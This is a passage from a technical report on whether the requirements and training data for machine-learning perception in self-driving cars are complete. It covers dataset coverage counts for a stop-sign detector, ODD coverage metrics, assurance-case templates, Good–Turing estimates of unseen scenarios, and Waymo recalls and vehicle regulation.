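| DR3 (accuracy) | Boxes that contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trained its labellers and checked a random sample |
| DR4 (balance) | An equal number of samples of every sign in the UK regulations | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
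| DR5 (completeness) | Samples of each viable combination of the listed features | The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

German images are a reasonable source for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries. They are a worse match for where signs appear in the image, because Germans drive on the right. DR1 is supposed to cover where the camera is mounted, but the check mentions only the camera's performance and resolution.

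Removing German signs satisfies DR2 but doesn't add the British signs missing from German roads. DR4 requires those signs, and Hawkins doesn't report that anyone added them. Merging the wildlife warnings is sensible if the car responds to all of them in the same way, but DR4 as worded applies to each sign separately.

DR3 has a simpler flaw. A box around the entire image meets the requirement because it contains the whole sign, but it gives the network no useful information about the sign's position. Requiring the smallest box that contains the sign would fix this.

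None of the five requirements specifies that training and test data must be independent. The team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If the images include several video frames of the same sign, the split could put some in each set, and the network would be tested on signs used to train it. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public mapping datasets whose training and test sets contained the same places. Measured performance dropped significantly once the researchers separated the places. Hawkins has people outside the development team create a further dataset for verification, which reduces this risk.

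The synthetic rain raises a similar problem. The team adds rain and glare with generative AI and fog with simple mathematical models, then checks random samples of the AI-generated images. It also alters images for the verification dataset when it can't get real ones. If the same generator supplies both the training and verification datasets, the network could learn to handle the generator's rain, pass verification and still fail in real rain. Keeping some real rainy images for testing would help detect this.

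### Are there enough images?

Hawkins doesn't count the combinations in DR5, and the published table of how the images are distributed has dashes instead of numbers, so the following count is not from Hawkins.

The six features in the robustness requirement MLR2 give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the features present in the samples for all classes. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 combinations of features and class, and the dataset has about 52,000 images. Even if every image showed a different combination, about 22,300 combinations (30%) would be missing.

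The dataset may still meet DR5, which covers only "viable" combinations. If glare couldn't occur in heavy rain, thick fog or the dark, there would be 918 viable combinations and 39,474 cells, so 52,000 images could be enough. But oncoming headlights cause glare in the dark, so a team that ruled out those combinations would leave a real hazard out of its data. Merging classes also reduces the number of cells. With 30 classes instead of 43, there would be 51,840 cells even if every combination were viable.

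But real images aren't spread evenly over the cells. If 1% of the images show heavy rain and 1% show a severely damaged sign, and the two are unrelated, only about five images in the dataset show both. One image per cell is also very little evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the network detects at least 95% of stop signs in one combination, a team needs 59 independent test images without a miss. For all 1,728 combinations, that comes to 101,952 images of stop signs alone.

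The team's check found a shortage at one level of one feature, heavy rain. To check DR5 itself, the team would need a list of the viable combinations, a reason for excluding each of the others, and the number of real and synthetic images in each cell.

### Covering pairs and triples

The usual reply is that a dataset doesn't need every full combination. It can cover every pair of feature values, or every triple, somewhere in the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. For the stop-sign features, the targets are much smaller:

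| Combinations to cover | Six features | Six features and 43 sign classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 183 | 1,086 |
| Triples | 847 | 8,716 |
| Full combinations | 1,728 | 74,304 |

Each image covers 21 pairs, including those that involve its sign class. If every combination were viable, 172 well-chosen images could cover all the pairs.

Some evidence for this approach comes from ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures. It also warns that a fault may involve more inputs than the chosen t. The 90% figure may not hold for neural networks, because a network has no explicit branches that each depend on a few inputs.

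*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example of how networks can be sensitive to combinations of properties. A detector found both a car and a pedestrian when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When both were white, it missed the car. With a different type of vehicle, also white, it found the vehicle but missed the pedestrian. A test set could contain every pair of these properties and still lack the three-way combination that causes a miss.

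Hawkins also gives an example that combines three conditions. On the advice of domain experts, the team adds verification images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light. A dataset could cover each pair of these conditions in separate images and never show all three together. Covering every combination of three conditions would include this case but could miss one that also needed damage to the sign.

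*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* uses the same measure to compare two datasets, by calculating the share of combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data. If the share is 0, the test data contains no new combinations, so a good test score is little evidence of how the network handles new ones.

### Conditions missing from the list

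Snow isn't among the six features, so a dataset could contain thousands of images of every combination in DR5 and no snowy roads. If the team then added snow as a feature with four levels, the number of combinations would rise to 6,912, and coverage would fall from 100% to 25% with no change to the images.

Hawkins calls the list simplified, and a real project might include snow or exclude it from the ODD. The list also omits distance, although the detector must find signs up to 80 metres away, so a dataset of close-ups could satisfy DR5. A reviewer who looked for data supporting the 80-metre requirement would find this gap. The omission of snow would be harder to find this way, because none of the three safety requirements mentions weather.

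*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes comparing the ODD engineers have defined with the conditions recorded in their data, and using the differences to plan further collection. This would reveal the missing snow if the ODD included it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls first for test cases to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Both methods can find data that falls short of the definition, but they depend on the definition including the right conditions.

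### How practitioners specify data

In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on critical ML systems, mostly in the automotive and telecommunications industries. Six said that requirements for data variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain and snow. Another described a requirement that images contain a road, which didn't specify the kind of road. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on developing ML models. ISO/PAS 8800, published after these interviews, requires a data specification, but none of the clause 11 requirements that Hawkins lists specifies how much of the data must show conditions such as snow.

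Later interviews suggest that the difficulty has persisted. *RE for AI in Practice* draws on 19 interviews held between September 2024 and February 2025, and gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of them. Participants described uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. The same question matters for SMIRK, which often missed its simulated construction worker. Some teams could annotate only 20% of their collected data, and some annotators skipped difficult cases to meet quotas. A team should therefore measure coverage on its annotated data, because the images left unannotated may be the ones it most needs.

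Even a good specification goes out of date. Participants in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* described sensor upgrades that changed resolution, range or field of view before anyone had updated all the related requirements. For the stop-sign detector, a new camera would require repeating the check on DR1. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a card for negotiating annotation requirements and a template for specifying them by scenario. These could at least reveal disagreements about construction workers before labelling starts.

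### Measuring coverage of the ODD

Some of the most detailed recent work on measuring coverage comes from aviation, where guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for test data that covers the whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied a counting method to a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft:

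1. They divided five variables, such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, into bins. This gave 55,296,000 combinations.
2. They left out the system's previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which reduced the number to 192,000.
3. They removed combinations that can't lead to a near collision. For example, ten seconds before closest approach, an aircraft can close a vertical gap of at most about 633 feet to within the 100-foot danger threshold. This left 76,416.
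4. They counted a combination as covered if at least one record fell into it.

The dataset had 1.97 million records but covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers expected a low figure because they had collected the data for other purposes, but the result shows that a large dataset can still have low coverage. Their script also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

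Most of the reduction came from step 2, and it holds only if the other aircraft flies level. Step 3 is more reliable because it rests on the physics of flight. A team working on road signs has no comparable equation for determining whether glare and heavy rain can occur together. Stefani and colleagues also call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a record in a bin shows that someone tested the system there but not that it behaved correctly.

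Coverage is only half of what EASA asks for. The data must also be representative, meaning that conditions appear about as often as the ODD prescribes. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the intended share of condition x, Q(x) is its share in the data, and D is 0 when the two shares match for every condition. The researchers suggest treating values of D below 0.05 as excellent and values from 0.3 to 0.5 as poor, though these limits are only guidelines.

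Two invented examples show that a dataset can be complete without being representative, or the reverse. If it rains 10% of the time and a team makes half its images rainy so that the network learns rain well, D is about 0.37, which counts as poor. If it snows 0.5% of the time and the data contains no snow, D is about 0.04, which counts as excellent. The method gives empty bins a share of one in a million to keep D finite. A completeness check would find the missing snow immediately, but only if snow had its own bin.

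## How can anyone judge that the set is complete enough?

Engineers can give reasons to believe that nothing important is missing from the requirements on an ML component, and other people can judge those reasons. Engineers can't prove that the requirements are complete, because checking against a list doesn't reveal what the list leaves out.

### Assurance arguments and claim points

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument for an AI system. ISO's free preview shows only the clause's headings, which include categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and the evaluation of the finished argument. Annex B gives an example structure about 14 pages long, but the annex is informative, so it sets no requirements.

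An assurance argument starts from a claim that is too broad to test and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. Take the claim that SMIRK's requirements are sufficient for safe braking. It could rest on two smaller claims:

- Every listed hazard has requirements that deal with it. The evidence is a table that links hazards to requirements.
- The list contains every important hazard. The evidence is the record of the hazard workshop.

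The hazard list is not as easy to check as the table. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues mark places like this with assurance claim points, which are black squares on the argument diagram that show where further assurance is needed. A team using AMLAS then explains separately why each point deserves confidence. For the hazard list, the team could state who attended the workshop, which accident records they consulted, and whether a second team working independently found any new hazards.

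AMLAS separates the claim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the allocated safety requirements from the claim that the model satisfies them. The claim points in this part of AMLAS concern data management and model learning, which support the satisfaction claim. A team worried about missing requirements would also want claim points on the validity claim.

Researchers disagree about whether confidence needs a separate argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) allows for separate arguments that the assumptions are complete. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) considers them unnecessary, because justified confidence in every premise and inference already gives confidence in the conclusion. For completeness, the two approaches differ mostly in where the justification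 appears, since both require a written explanation of why the hazard list should be believed.

Hawkins starts the assurance argument for the stop-sign detector as soon as its three safety requirements exist, so the team could find a weak justification for them before collecting any data.

### Adelard's template

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their template supports the claim that requirements are sufficient for safety by dividing it into three:

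- The requirements are well-defined, meaning clear, testable and feasible.
- They are complete, meaning that they address every applicable safety issue.
- They are valid, meaning that they reduce risk to a tolerable level and as far as is reasonably practicable.

The categories overlap. Bloomfield and colleagues classify the assumption that pedestrians always use crossings as a possible validity problem, but the Tempe crash shows that it can also result in a missing requirement. They accept the overlap and require all three properties.

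The argument for completeness rests on safety analysis, on safety laws and standards, and on wider laws and principles such as fairness. The safety analysis passes if it adequately covers all the hazardous situations the team has identified. A second template, on hazard analysis, addresses whether the team has identified them all. Bloomfield and colleagues concede there that completeness is hard to demonstrate, and ask the team to show that it used all reasonable means to find the hazards. A reviewer can check that claim, but it is weaker than a claim that every hazard has been found.

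Adelard held two workshops at which experts looked for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the templates. The resulting table for requirements lists 18. Five of them bear on whether a set is sufficient:

| Objection | Proposed answer | Weakness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can identify all hazardous events | Use simulation to find possible accident sequences | Simulated pedestrians do only what the simulator allows |
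| There may be no established standards to follow | Use good practice, justify deviations, analyse risks thoroughly and deploy in a limited way | A limited deployment still exposes the public to unknown hazards |
| Requirements may become inconsistent between levels | Have a broad range of experts review them | The experts may share a false assumption |
| Numerical requirements may be wrong | Use conservative figures and consult ML experts | A cautious average can hide a condition in which the network always fails |
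| Requirements may miss long-term issues such as sensor calibration | Apply HAZOP to the deployment | Somebody in the room has to know how sensors age |

ISO/PAS 8800 has since weakened the objection about standards. The objection about hazardous events is as strong as it was in 2021, and simulation only partly answers it. A simulator can combine known elements in ways nobody considered, such as a cyclist swerving around a van as its door opens, but it can't introduce a kind of road user that its developers left out.

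The team writes each objection into the argument and tries to answer it with evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that this can go on indefinitely, since anyone who doubts the reviewers should also doubt their list of objections. They are somewhat reassured that every objection already had a place in the overall case. But this is weak support, because almost any objection fits under a heading as broad as "hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios".

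### Assurance 2.0

The Adelard templates draw on a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method calls for two things that many safety arguments lack: deductive steps, in which the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, and evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite.

The argument about SMIRK is easy to make deductive. If every listed hazard has adequate requirements, and the list contains every hazard, then every hazard has adequate requirements. The conclusion now follows from the premises, and the doubtful premise, that the list contains every hazard, is explicit.

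The demand for evidence is harder to meet, because a hazard table with no empty rows would look the same whether the list was complete or missing half the hazards. An independent second analysis is better evidence, because it would probably find something new if the list had large gaps. In NHTSA's lane-centering study, for example, a second method of analysis found a hazard that the analysts merged into an existing one.

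Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving. They work at the University of Warwick and Wayve, a self-driving company. They criticise the Adelard templates for having no systematic way to divide up the argument, and propose one:

1. Divide development into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
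2. Divide each of these phases into the steps of its own lifecycle.
3. Examine each step under six headings from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment.

This gives a team at least 18 places to look for missing arguments, including the period after deployment, which is easy to neglect. Chen and colleagues present the result as a way to identify a complete set of safety arguments. The method can ensure that every heading has an entry, but not that the entries under it are complete. For example, a team could list rain, glare and darkness under "environment" and miss a stopped school bus.

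### Estimating what testing has not found

A team can estimate how much is missing from how often something new still turns up. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Suppose a test fleet records N encounters with pedestrians and sorts them into kinds, and N₁ of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

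Here is an invented record of 1,000 encounters:

| Kind of encounter | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Adult using a crossing | 610 |
| Adult crossing elsewhere | 240 |
| Adult with a child | 90 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 38 |
| Wheelchair user | 15 |
| Person on stilts | 2 |
| Five other kinds, including a person lying in the road | 1 each |

Five kinds appear once, so the estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This makes sense because if we remove one encounter at random, the chance that its kind is absent from the other 999 is exactly 5 in 1,000. If a fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, we could therefore expect about 50 of them to be of kinds that the test never recorded.

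ISO 21448 calls for developers to estimate the risk from unknown scenarios. This formula can mislead them in several ways, though it seems to offer a simple start.

The method assumes that the encounters are a random sample, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains. It needs no assumption about how common each kind of encounter is, but the test has to resemble later driving. An estimate from summer in Arizona doesn't apply to winter in Michigan. The estimate also fails if engineers seek out difficult scenes, although that is otherwise a sensible way to test.

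The estimate depends on how the team defines a kind. If somebody files the five single encounters under "other pedestrian", that kind has been seen five times, so N₁ and the estimate both fall to zero, although the road is no safer. The team should therefore settle its categories before it counts. Even then, if nobody records the colour of people's clothes, a person in a dark coat counts as a kind already seen.

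Chance also affects the estimate a great deal because so few kinds were seen only once. Another 1,000 encounters on the same roads could easily produce two new kinds seen only once, or nine. The estimate also covers only the total probability of everything unseen, a limit that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes in most earlier work. The 0.5% could be one fairly common kind or thousands of rare ones, and what it covers could be harmless or deadly.

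More testing may reduce the unseen share only slowly. If the frequencies of the rare kinds fall with the square of their rank, so that the 100th is a hundred times rarer than the tenth, the unseen share falls with the square root of the number of encounters. Reducing it from 0.5% to 0.05% then takes 100,000 encounters, and reaching one in two million takes 100 billion. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a distribution like this, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even if every known hazard is under control.

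A kind that has appeared only once is not well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with less than a required minimum of data. The minimum worked out earlier for stop signs was 59 examples. If each kind in the invented record needs that many, about 6% of future encounters would be of kinds with too few examples, 12 times the share that would be of kinds never seen.

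The estimate is therefore more useful for rejecting a claim of completeness than for supporting one. The team should keep looking while new kinds keep appearing, but if they stop, it may just have found most of what its test routes and categories can reveal.

### What the operating records must contain

All of this depends on what the cars record. Kizito Salako and Rabiu Tsoho Muhammad found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a log without enough detail about failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

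The paper's example is a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In one set of conditions, such as a dry city junction by day, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. It intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. If a log recorded only the total of four failures, the number of missed interventions could be anything from zero to four, and each one might have led to a crash. Counting all four as missed interventions would imply that the monitor never intervened without need, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

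Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference to handle this uncertainty. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, such as a degree of confidence that the monitor meets its target. The method then gives the lowest confidence in the final claim that is consistent with those beliefs and the log. Salako and Muhammad accept that the basic model's assumption of independent decisions is approximate at best.

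Someone also has to judge which decisions were right. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They judge the result against a safety condition they specified in advance. The study doesn't model mistakes in these judgements.

That safety condition is the weak point in judging completeness. If it covers only collisions, a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is logged as a success, and even a million such successes would not reveal the missing requirement.

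### Robotaxi recalls

Operation on public roads is the last check, because it doesn't depend on the developers' list of scenarios. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this check, and its headings include field data collection and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Robotaxi recalls show the kinds of problems this check can find.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The software includes features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, it sometimes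 classified the car as blocking the bus and moved the car forward.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, after such events increased, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Waymo doesn't state that a requirement was missing, and the space for a description of the cause is blank. Two explanations fit the facts:

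- The requirements told the car to stay stopped and also to keep out of the way, but didn't settle which came first. The remedy suggests this, since the new software no longer puts moving aside above staying stopped. This would be an insufficiency of specification.
- The requirements did settle it, but the new prediction software broke the rule and the tests missed the change. The timing suggests this, since the features for priority vehicles had been there before August without causing the problem.

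Both could be true. Either way, the cars often slowed or stopped at first, so Waymo had evidently considered school buses. A reviewer with a list of scenarios might well have marked school buses as covered.

The correction may not have been enough. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation in October 2025. In November 2026 the agency began examining the correction in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately. A team that adds a requirement after a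 failure therefore also has to check on the road that the new requirement is sufficient.

A second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and concerns flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Because the car detected the water, a larger set of flood images might not have helped. The car may have had no requirement to stop, but Waymo doesn't say so, and a correct requirement implemented incorrectly could have led to the same behavior.

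On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather controls and map changes as an interim remedy. As with ice and fog, the restriction works only if something detects in time where and when a road may flood.

Waymo issued another recall in June 2026, covering 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In November it issued two more, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026). That makes at least five recalls in twelve months. They involve four or five kinds of scenario, depending on whether a closed lane counts as a construction zone, and the same difficulty affects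 the Good–Turing estimate.

### Who decides?

The first outside judgement usually comes from an assessor who didn't develop the system. Under ISO 26262, the integrity level of a function determines how independent the assurance work must be. To find missing requirements, the assessor should write a separate list of hazards before reading the team's.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles before they go on sale. The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and submit its safety concept, including its hazard analysis. The approval authority assesses that concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management and has the vehicle tested. The regulation also sets a minimum list of traffic scenarios to consider where they are relevant to the ODD. This gives the authority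 a starting point that the manufacturer didn't write, although a scenario missing from both the regulation's list and the manufacturer's analysis would still go unnoticed.

UN Regulation No. 157 has applied to automated lane keeping since January 2021. It, too, requires the manufacturer to open its safety analysis to inspection. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations set a target of June 2026 for adopting broader rules on automated driving systems. The drafts combine a safety case from the manufacturer with an audit, tests and reporting on vehicles in use.

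Under these rules, manufacturers don't have to prove that they have found every requirement. The authority decides whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough, and can later change that decision based on reports from the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale, so NHTSA mostly judges the requirements afterwards, through investigations and recalls.
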